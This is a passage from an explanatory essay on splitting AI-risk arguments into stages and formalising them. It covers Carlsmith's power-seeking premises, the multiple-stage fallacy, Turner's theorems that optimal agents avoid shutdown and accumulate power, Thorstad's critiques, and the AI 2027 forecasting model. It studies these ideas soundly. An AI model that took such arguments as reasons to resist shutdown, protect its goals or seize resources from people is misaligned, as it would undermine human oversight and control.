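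In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not publish new credences for the premises. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 80% would be enough on its own to bring the estimate above 10%. A reader who now thinks premise 1 is 95% likely, and changes nothing else, gets 7.5%. But if such systems arrive early, people have less time to learn how to make them safe, so it would be odd to leave the other premises unchanged.

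### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve people reviewed the report and gave estimates of their own. Half of them put the overall risk at 2% or less, and three put it at 30% or more. The table shows six reviewers' estimates, in percent. The overall estimates are not always the product of the probabilities given for the premises.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
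| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |

The table shows how splitting a claim into stages can help find out why people disagree. Thorstad's estimate is less than a millionth of Kokotajlo's, and nearly all of the gap comes from premises 3 and 5. Multiplying Thorstad's other four credences gives 4%. The two would therefore do better to debate premises 3 and 5 than whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

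Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. The highest estimate came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave credences of 85%, 95% and 95% to a shorter version with three premises, which multiply to 77%. His quick credences for all six premises multiplied to 69%. He thought both figures were too low, and attributed this partly to breaking the claim into stages.

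### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the same institute, calls this problem the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His main example is from August 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Since 0.5^6 is 1.6%, he put Trump's overall chance at about 2%.

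By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%, and he went on to win the nomination. Yudkowsky thought 2% might have been a reasonable forecast of Trump's chance of the nomination before the first stage. He thought Silver's mistake was to assume that Trump would still have only an even chance at each of the last two stages after passing the first four.

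The first of the three parts of the fallacy Yudkowsky describes is failing to condition far enough on success at earlier stages. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, with an 85% chance of passing each of six stages, and that otherwise he had a 40% chance at each. His chance of passing the first stage is then about 45%. Using 45% throughout gives a 0.8% chance of passing all six. The right answer is 4.1%, because each success makes it more likely that he is an unusually effective campaigner. If he passes the first four stages, his chance of passing the fifth is 71%.

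Forecasters may know this in principle and still not adjust enough. Yudkowsky suspects that people update much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. Someone who thinks a candidate is a joke will find it hard to imagine that the candidate has won New Hampshire, and harder to give sensible odds for what would happen next.

People also avoid high probabilities. If they give every stage roughly even odds, the total depends mainly on the number of stages. Soares points out that even odds give 1 in 64 (1.6%) for six premises and 1 in 8 (12.5%) for three, and that 5% lies between them. A forecaster who never goes above 80% will give a ten-stage event at most an 11% chance, even if the right probability is 95% for each stage and therefore about 60% for the event.

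Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this. The market's 75% corresponded to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention, and a pundit who gave either figure would have sounded reckless. A motivated sceptic can make the final probability as small as they like by adding stages.

Finally, people ignore other routes to the same outcome. Project Cyclops, a NASA study of how to search for intelligent life elsewhere, compared estimates of how rarely such life arises to an old proof that nobody exists. Your parents had to meet, as did your grandparents and everyone before them, and each time the right chromosomes had to combine. Multiplying the probabilities of all these events gives practically zero. But if those people had married others, a different generation would have been born. The calculation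 is correct for the probability that one particular person would exist, but it doesn't help estimate the probability that anyone would.

Yudkowsky's own example doesn't support his advice to avoid the method entirely. If Silver had kept 50% for the first four stages and used 80% and 90% for the last two, he would have reached 4.5%, still a confident forecast that Trump would lose. One failure also doesn't show much about a method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

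### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the odds that cryonics would work for him. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied to the charge point by point. He had estimated each probability on the assumption that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong, as he had explained in a footnote. He had also tried to imagine the later stages properly. For instance, he thought it unlikely that running a simulated person would be too expensive, because any society that had got that far would have cheap and powerful computers.

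Kaufman had also considered other routes and found them negligible. He put the chance of reviving a frozen body directly at under 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect it are toxic. He had wanted cryonics to work and had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up, so he was not a motivated sceptic. He admitted one problem with his first version, in which several categories for "other" failures added up to a 75% chance of failure.

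More generally, Kaufman points to online businesses, which often estimate the share of visitors who will buy something by multiplying the shares who get through each page. He says this works much better than guessing the final figure. But such a business can measure most of those shares, and it soon finds out if its estimate is wrong. Nobody has that kind of record for the stages of an AI catastrophe. Kaufman's critic had offered two examples, so it was fair for Kaufman to ask readers for more cases of the method succeeding or failing.

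Other defenders point out that the product rule is exact, so the "fallacy" is only a set of mistakes people make when estimating the probabilities. This is correct, but intelligent people keep making the same mistakes with the method, so it needs extra precautions.

Carlsmith had anticipated most of these problems. He warns in his report that people may not adjust enough for earlier premises, that adding premises may lower the final estimate, and that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. But he points out that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. In his replies to Soares, he gives the example of someone who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. That prediction has several unlikely parts, and treating it as a single event would make its probability easier to overestimate.

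His solution is to choose stages that show what connects them. If Trump's chance depends mainly on whether he is an effective campaigner, then "Trump is an effective campaigner" should be a premise with its own probability. This seems right, but identifying the connecting causes takes a good deal of understanding. Someone who understood the 2016 primaries well enough to write down that premise already knew most of what a good forecast required.

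### The choice of which outcome to split

Carlsmith also restated his argument positively, as six ways humanity could avoid the catastrophe. For example, advanced systems might be impossible, there might be little incentive to build them, or safe ones might be easy enough to build. This version gave a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. He meant it mainly as a check on whether people assign low probabilities to any claim in order to sound sceptical.

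Soares objected that comparing the two versions cannot reveal a bias from the number of stages, because in both of them six things must go wrong for catastrophe to happen, and any one going right is enough for safety. Even odds at each stage give safety a 63 in 64 chance, which is the same as a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe. He suggested splitting survival into stages instead. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Someone who wanted to sound suitably uncertain might assign these 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

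Together with the original calculation, this puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% and of survival at 22.5%, which leaves 72.5% unaccounted for. Both sets of credences look moderate, but they cannot both be right, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions. For example, a mediocre research culture could still solve an easy problem. The calculation therefore also needs the probability that humanity survives when at least one condition fails. If that probability is 60%, the total chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.6, or 69%. If it is 10%, the total is 30%. The disagreement is then about this probability, which the three conditions do little to settle.

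Eli Lifland, another reviewer, made a related complaint. Players of strategy games often think about winning positions, and he thought people should do the same with AI. Readers who ask how catastrophe might happen tend to picture one system going wrong. Asking what lasting safety requires makes them notice that *every* developer has to refrain from deploying a dangerous system, now and later. Very high probabilities can be reasonable for events that need only one careless actor among many. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%.

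Carlsmith thought that a broad focus on winning would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse safe AI systems or whether the future would be mediocre. That is a good reason not to decompose "everything goes well", but a weaker reason not to decompose "no AI system disempowers humanity", which is all we need for a comparison.

A similar problem arises when people treat safety as a series of barriers. *AI Survival Stories*, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes ways in which humanity might survive, all of which must fail for it to be destroyed. If there were four independent barriers, each with an even chance of failing, the chance of destruction would be 1 in 16. Barriers that fail for the same reason protect less well than their number suggests. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that, for someone with no reason to favour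 either outcome, the probability of destruction is higher than it first seems because of how the barriers relate to one another.

### Listing many routes to an outcome

An argument can also make an outcome look too likely. Suppose someone lists ten ways that AI could cause a disaster and gives each a probability of 10%, because that feels about as low as a reasonable person could go. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one happens is 65%. If the probability of each should be 2%, the total is 18%. People who call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, often skip the numbers and rely on the length of the list to persuade.

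Psychologists have good evidence that lists have this effect. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. The judged probability of A, as opposed to B, is

s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s is the support that each description brings to mind. Naming the parts of A usually brings more support to mind than naming A as a whole. Suppose "natural causes" and "unnatural causes" of death both have a support of 4, so the judged probability of natural causes is 0.5. If "heart disease" has a support of 3, "cancer" 2 and "other natural causes" 2, the total for natural causes becomes 7, and its judged probability rises to 0.64. Nothing about how people die has changed.

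In Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people judged death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" to be more likely than death from "natural causes". To test whether people might have taken the longer wording as a hint, the researchers told people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could take an arbitrary digit as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

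The same effect appeared when physicians at Stanford read about a woman in an emergency department and gave probabilities for possible diagnoses. Some saw two diagnoses and "none of the above", while others saw a list with three more diagnoses separated out from "none of the above". The total probability for everything other than the first two diagnoses should have been the same in both groups, but it was higher in the group with the longer list. Karmarkar (2022) summarises the research as showing that listing causes generally makes an outcome seem more likely, though there are exceptions.

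Tversky and Koehler found a smaller effect when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask in how many of 1,000 futures a route leads to disaster. The effect of lists also complicates the multiple-stage fallacy, because a list of ten things that must all go right can easily turn into a list of ten things that could go wrong, and listing them makes failure seem more likely. Kaufman's categories for "other" failures may be an example.

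Conditioning matters here too, usually in the opposite direction. If none of the first five routes has led to disaster, that is some evidence that AI systems are easier to control than people feared, so the next five should get lower probabilities than they had at the start. A writer who judges each route separately overlooks this, just as Silver overlooked what Trump's early victories would show about his later chances.

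### Ranges instead of single numbers

Nobody knows that premise 3 has a probability of exactly 40%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argued that replacing such figures with ranges changes the result a great deal. He wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if advanced AI is built. He searched two online forums for models that assigned a probability to each stage of an AI catastrophe and found eleven: Carlsmith's original and ten reviews that reused it.

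A small example shows how his argument works. If there are two stages, and each independently has an even chance of having a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, the average for each stage is 0.5. The product is 0.01 in a quarter of cases, 0.09 in half of them and 0.81 in the remaining quarter. Its average is 0.25, the same as 0.5 × 0.5, but in three quarters of cases the product is 0.09 or less. A product is high only when every number in it is high, so the distribution becomes more lopsided as stages are added.

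Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts, about how likely each stage would be if somebody built advanced AI. He used their answers to generate many synthetic forecasts. The risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was below 3% in more than half of these, and below 1% in about a third. His best estimate was 1.6%. He concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that funders should spend more on finding out whether we do, for example by studying how likely AI systems are to be easy to align with human intentions.

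The 1.6% figure depends on how Bates averaged the forecasts. Their ordinary average is nearly 10%. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which is found by multiplying the odds from n forecasts together and taking the nth root. Some statisticians and forecasters recommend this method for combining different people's opinions.

Critics replied that the geometric mean of the odds is the wrong average for someone who is unsure which probability is correct. Suppose you think a gamble has either a 1% or a 49% chance of paying off, and you consider the two equally likely. Your overall chance is 25%. If the gamble pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, you gain $5 on average by accepting. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of only 9%, so you would refuse if you relied on it. The critics are right that the ordinary average is the relevant one for deciding what to bet or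 how much to spend on prevention, and it is not especially low.

Bates said his main point was about the distribution, not the average. That point is open to objection too, because a wide distribution can be just another way of describing the same credence. We can describe a 10% risk as an even chance of 1% or 19%, or as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%. Both descriptions can be correct for the same urn of balls, depending on which stage of the draw we treat as fixed. The spread is useful only when it reflects something people could find out or change, such as whether AI systems are easy to align.

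Multiplying can also give the wrong answer if you first average several people's credences for each premise. Suppose you think Garfinkel and Lifland are equally likely to be right. Their overall estimates are 0.4% and 30%, so yours should be about 15%. But if you average their credences for each of the six premises and multiply the averages, you get 6%. This is too low because the first four premises coming true would be strong evidence that Lifland was right, so your credence in premise 5 should then be 78%, not the simple average of 55%.

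Something like this may have affected the survey. When Bates asked people directly for the chance of catastrophe, the average answer was 23%, while multiplying the average answers for the stages gave 19%. Among the self-described experts, the figures were 39% and 30%. These gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, but they are modest, and nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth.

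The ranges also don't cover uncertainty about the model's structure. Every synthetic forecast assumes that catastrophe requires every stage to occur, and critics thought that allowing for other routes would raise the estimate. Other changes could lower it, such as including the possibility that researchers solve the alignment problem before anyone builds dangerous systems.

### Checking a decomposition

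The most useful check is to break down the opposite outcome too and see whether the two totals add up to 100%. Tversky and Koehler found that people's direct estimates for a claim and its denial usually add up to about 100%, so the inconsistency tends to appear only after splitting both.

In the AI example, the chance that one developer's choices settle how the technology is used came out at 0.53, including other routes, so the chance that influence stays shared must be 0.47. Suppose a reader thinks influence will stay shared if three conditions hold: rivals keep pace with the leader (0.6), they don't merge with it, given that they keep pace (0.8), and customers and governments can play the companies off against each other, given the first two (0.8). The chance that all three hold is 0.38, which leaves 0.09 for every other way influence could stay shared. At least one condition fails with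 probability 0.62, so the chance of shared influence in that case is 0.09/0.62, or about 14%. That looks low, because a government could regulate a lone leader, so the 0.53 is probably too high.

It also helps to write down a direct estimate before splitting the claim, so that the product can't influence it. If the two differ by a factor of five, at least one is wrong, and the reader can look for the stage responsible. Changing the number of stages is another test, since the total shouldn't depend on it. Carlsmith's three-premise version gave 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5% again. He didn't think this ruled out much, because he was already used to the six premises. Someone who had never seen them would provide a better test.

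Before choosing a probability for a later stage, a reader can write a few sentences explaining how the earlier stages came true. If AI research has sped up several-fold and one company is far ahead, the company may have found a method that others don't understand, or it may have bought most of the computer chips. Rivals' chances of catching up differ between these two cases. If one cause keeps appearing in the explanations, it should become a separate premise.

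A long list of routes needs similar treatment, except that the reader should judge each route on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. It also helps to check whether the total would stay about the same if the list were merged into two or three broad categories. If ten routes add up to 65% but the three categories that contain them add up to 25%, the extra 40 points may have come from the length of the list.

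## Turning an informal argument into a formal one

Splitting a claim into stages makes people state their probabilities, but the stages can still contain vague words, such as the "large" lead in claim (3). *Formalisation* means restating an argument in exact definitions and rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can check whether the conclusion follows.

An argument can be more or less formal. Each of these four common forms exposes some errors and leaves others:

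| Form | Errors it exposes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered premises | Missing premises, words that change meaning | False premises, steps that only look valid |
| Mathematical model with theorems | Conclusions that don't follow from the assumptions | Assumptions that don't fit the real case, slips in the proof |
| Quantitative simulation | Results that depend heavily on one guess | Badly chosen equations, coding mistakes, missing causes |
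| Proof checked by computer | Slips in the proof | Definitions that don't mean what the author intended, false axioms |

### Numbered premises

Suppose someone argues that power helps with almost any goal, so capable AI systems will seek it and people will lose it. With numbers, the argument looks like this:

1. Power helps with almost any goal.
2. Capable AI systems pursue whatever helps with their goals.
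3. So capable AI systems will pursue power.
4. A system that pursues power takes it from people.
5. So capable AI systems will take power from people.

Claim 1 is plausible if "power" means the ability to get things done, which a person gains by saving money or keeping an afternoon free, but claim 4 is plausible only if "power" means control over others. A robot that charges its battery overnight gains power in the first sense and takes nothing from anyone. If we write "ability" in claims 1 and 3 and "control" in claims 4 and 5, the argument no longer works, because claim 3 is about ability and claim 4 is about control. It needs an extra premise, that taking control of people is often the best way to gain ability. That premise may be true, but it has to be defended, which was easy to miss when both senses were called "power".

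Researchers make this kind of mistake too. The AI researcher Alexander Turner describes nearly making it on his website, TurnTrout. He had argued in an essay that training a system with rewards need not produce a system that wants reward. When language models did a lot of "reward hacking" in 2025, he drafted a post conceding that he had been partly wrong. He then remembered that reward hacking means exploiting loopholes in how people have specified a task, and that his essay was not about this.

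People have used mathematics to try to establish whether claim 2 is true and how strongly a system would pursue what helps it, since numbering the claims doesn't show either.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same things, because those things are useful for so many goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives self-preservation as perhaps the most obvious case, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if you are still around. Another case is protecting your goals from change, since an agent that wants more paperclips will get fewer if somebody alters it to want fewer.

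The best-known attempt to prove something of this kind is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at a conference in 2021. Their model is a *Markov decision process*, a set of states with actions that lead from one state to another. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy earns more reward over time. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

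POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V(s, R) is the most reward an agent can collect from s onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

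Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets that state's reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the state has a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead pick either of two states and stay there, it picks the one with the higher reward. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the state it chooses from has a power of 2/3.

The main theorems are about which actions are optimal under "most" reward functions. For example, suppose an agent can switch itself off for good, or stay on and settle in state A or state B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three final states. "Off" gets the 3 in only two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. With 99 alternatives to "off" and 100 different rewards, staying on is optimal in 99% of the assignments.

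Turner and colleagues proved a general version. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second. This implies that an agent that maximises its long-run average reward tends to avoid any single final state, including shutdown. In the game Pac-Man, dying leads straight to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. Most reward functions for Pac-Man's world therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's score. The sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the guaranteed share from one half to three quarters in a toy example, and suggested that in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million favours dying immediately.

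These results assume that the number of states is finite, that the agent follows an optimal policy, and that it always knows which state it is in. The proofs also give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, though Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some than others. They caution that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

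Exact proofs also showed that, contrary to a natural guess, optimal policies don't always seek power in the sense of the definition. An informal argument could easily have missed this. In one small example, a move that gives a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and a move that gives 2/3 is optimal for the rest. The more powerful move opens up three final states, but the other leads more directly to two of them, and the best of the three is usually one of those two.

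An earlier model, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, deals with resources. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent adds up how much it values the state of each one. If the agent doesn't care about a region and can get more resources out of it than it puts in, it will strip the region whenever those resources would add value elsewhere. If it does care about the region, it will still strip it when the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

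The illustration is a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and values them more in some regions than in others. It can burn a 1 to get a unit of energy, leaving useless disorder behind, and use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose a 1 is worth 1 point in the region where people live and 3 points elsewhere. Burning a 1 in the human region to make one elsewhere loses 1 point and gains 3, so the agent continues until there are no 1s left to burn in the human region or no 0s left to convert elsewhere.

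*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, says the model is meant to make an existing intuition precise and is "not intended to be surprising." In this model, an intelligent agent would trade with others only as long as it gained more by trading than by taking what they had.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave one of the lowest estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers, doubts that these theorems support the informal argument about AI. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raised five challenges to both models. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, June 2026) concentrated on Turner's model and kept three main challenges. The papers share an author and much of their text, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

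He begins by separating three claims that people often run together:

- Some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's premises depend on the last claim. Thorstad argues that the theorems support, at best, the weaker ones, so anyone who cites them for the last claim has changed the premise. The theorems' definition of power has the same weakness as the numbered argument above. Under this definition, an agent can seek power by putting itself in a better position to save the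 whales.

In their discussion, Turner and colleagues went further and conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad adds that even an agent that likes to keep its options open might have a reason not to disempower people, because doing so would leave it fewer agents to interact with. He takes this point from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that, with few assumptions about what agents want, one can show only that they tend to preserve their options, preserve their current goals, and leave less to chance.

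In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If there are three other final states, a quarter of the rearrangements favour a single shutdown state, but three quarters favour a Dreamland with nine states. If the counting argument is sound, developers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see that all the dreams are much the same, then the number of states was never much evidence about shutdown either.

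A defender could reply that nine ways of counting sheep aren't nine different outcomes, whereas the world outside contains many different outcomes. That seems true, but it relies on a judgment about which differences an agent cares about. The theorem was supposed to work without that judgment, so Thorstad's objection succeeds against the counting argument taken alone. The objection doesn't show that shutdown is an attractive option for real systems.

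Thorstad's other main objection in 2026 is that rearranging someone's values is a poor way to predict what they will do. A person might be able to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and value these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping has the highest value in only a quarter of the 24 possible rearrangements. That doesn't mean the person will probably commit a crime, because their upbringing didn't assign the values at random. Thorstad thinks the same applies to an AI system whose designers have chosen its training with some care.

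In the 2024 paper, Thorstad also objects to treating an agent as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. He adds that, in the universe of bits, designers could give the human region a high weight. If a 1 there counts for 5 and a 1 elsewhere counts for 3, resources flow towards people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had partly anticipated this, arguing that an agent that values our region highly would still fill it with as many 1s as it could, while people want something much more complicated. Thorstad replies that this is a claim about human preferences, which their theorems don't establish.

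He also suggests safeguards, such as multiplying the value of each action by the probability that people would not judge it a moral catastrophe. This takes one line of mathematics in the model but is much harder in practice because, as Carlsmith noted, developers can't set a system's aims directly. The formal model makes the critic's solution look easier than it is, just as it may have made the danger look more certain.

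### Replies and revisions

Turner has changed his mind about part of this work, though not for Thorstad's reasons. He first defended studying optimal policies as a simpler problem to solve before the realistic one, but he now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI safety. On TurnTrout, he writes that the original paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what a trained system is trying to get.

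The 2022 sequel drops the assumptions of optimal policies, full information and a finite number of options. It relies instead on *retargetability*. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing some setting, such as the reward function, changes which outcomes it steers towards. If many more settings lead to outcomes that require power than to outcomes that don't, most settings will produce power-seeking. This result covers agents that settle for a good enough outcome, and even some that pick a few plans at random and follow the best one. Turner thinks the sequel might apply to realistic training, and that we can learn something from it about agents that "care about things", such as how many diamonds exist.

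This answers the complaint that real systems are never optimal, but not the objection about rearranged values, because "most settings" still includes settings that no developer would choose. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged in the first paper that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but said it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. That reply is reasonable but is an informal claim about how difficult the engineering is, so the argument again depends on something outside the mathematics.

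*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but argues that the idea may not predict much, since we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

Thorstad's evidence that real systems are safer than the models is also weak. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research if it were told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that a language model can recognise the problem, but it is much weaker evidence of what a system would do over a long task when nobody had pointed the problem out.

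The theorems therefore support a narrower claim than the informal argument does. If people knew nothing about how an agent got its goals, and each outcome counted separately, they should expect the agent to avoid shutdown. How far this applies to real systems depends on how training shapes goals, which the theorems do not address.

### A simulation of AI timelines

A simulation is useful for arguments about when something will happen and by how much. In April 2025 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent, along with a model of when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive. titotal explains in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the term means an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

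One version of the model extends the trend in METR's time horizons:

1. Start with the current horizon.
2. Choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need.
3. Choose how long each doubling takes, and whether later doublings take less time than earlier ones.
4. Allow for AI systems speeding up the research.

The program draws each input from a range, repeats the calculation many times, and reports the spread of dates. A second version starts from the date when AI systems master a set of research tasks, then adds time for the gaps between those tasks and the real job. The forecasters then used their judgment to adjust the results for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics.

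titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, published the critique in June 2025. Much of it concerns step 3. The forecasters gave a probability of about 45% to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

This never exceeds 10T, however large n is. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. titotal pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity by a fixed date almost regardless of where it starts. The table shows how long it would take to reach a 256-hour horizon, not counting any speed-up from AI research.

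| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| About 1 second | 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| About 1 millisecond | 30 | 150 months | 48 months |

On the superexponential curve, making today's systems a million times worse delays the result by only 15 months. The measured ability of current AI is supposed to be the main evidence in this version of the model, but under this assumption it hardly affects the answer. The answer depends mostly on the choice of 10%, for which there was little data.

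The forecasters justified allowing this kind of growth by arguing that an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a good reason to think that growth must speed up at some stage if such an AI is possible, but no reason to think that the speed-up has already begun or that it follows this particular curve.

A graph that the group had circulated was also a problem, because readers could easily have mistaken its curve for the output of the full simulation. The curve, on which each doubling took 15% less time than the last, had been chosen to reach a superhuman coder at roughly the date in the story.

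In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes, but disagreed with most of the other criticisms and denied that the problems added up to a bad model. The group had wanted to show where its estimates came from, even if the modelling was flawed, and to give others something to criticise and build on. The model succeeded on that measure, because a forecast of "probably within a few years" would not have given critics enough detail to produce the table above.

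Publishing the code doesn't guarantee that readers will find its problems, though. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response to titotal, is by someone who had already experimented with the simulation. They were suspicious of superexponential growth and set its probability to about zero, but they missed how strange the curve was and several other problems that titotal found.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, released an updated version in June 2025, shortly before the critique came out. titotal thought it dealt with some of the objections but not most. In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier models with the AI Futures Model, which has an explicit setting for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. At a value of 1, the horizon grows exponentially with *effective training compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.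 The date still depends heavily on that setting, but anyone can now see that it does and change the setting.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A *proof assistant*, such as Coq or Lean, is a program that guards against errors in a proof, which can go unnoticed even after publication. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a precise language, and a small core program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, unless the kernel itself has a fault. A long proof is then no riskier to trust than a short one, because the kernel checks every step equally reliably.

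The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky became a leading advocate of these programs after finding errors in his own work. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), he recalls lecturing in 1999 and 2000 on a paper from early in his career and discovering that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. The lemma couldn't be saved as stated, but a weaker, more complicated one was enough for his purposes. Groups of mathematicians had been studying the paper since 1993 without noticing the error. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct.

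He also describes a result that he and Mikhail Kapranov had published about ten years earlier. In 1998 Carlos Simpson circulated an argument that the result could not be true, but Voevodsky remained sure until 2013 that he and Kapranov were right. For fifteen years, reading both the proof and Simpson's argument did not settle the matter.

Andrzej Pelc argues in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2009) that mathematicians' confidence in a difficult theorem can't come from a formal derivation that nobody has written and perhaps nobody could write. Nobody knows, he says, whether the full derivation would be short enough for anyone to carry out, even with all the resources of the physical universe. He therefore rejects the view of some philosophers that ordinary proofs deserve trust because a mathematician could in principle expand them into complete formal derivations.

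Pelc's argument doesn't apply to theorems already formalised, such as the four-colour theorem in Coq. It seems right for other theorems, so confidence in them must come from another source, such as the many connections between claims that Viteri and DeDeo studied.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. Many came with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026).

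For a result with a Lean proof, a reader has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that the proof doesn't assume anything extra. That may take some expertise, but it is far less work than following the proof. Without a Lean proof, somebody has to follow every step. If each proof had 100 steps and the model made an uncorrected mistake in one step out of 1,000, about 10% of the manuscripts would contain a mistake, and readers wouldn't know which ones. Readers also can't rely on the author's reputation, as they did with Voevodsky, though his case suggests they shouldn't rely on it too much.

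### The match between definitions and the world

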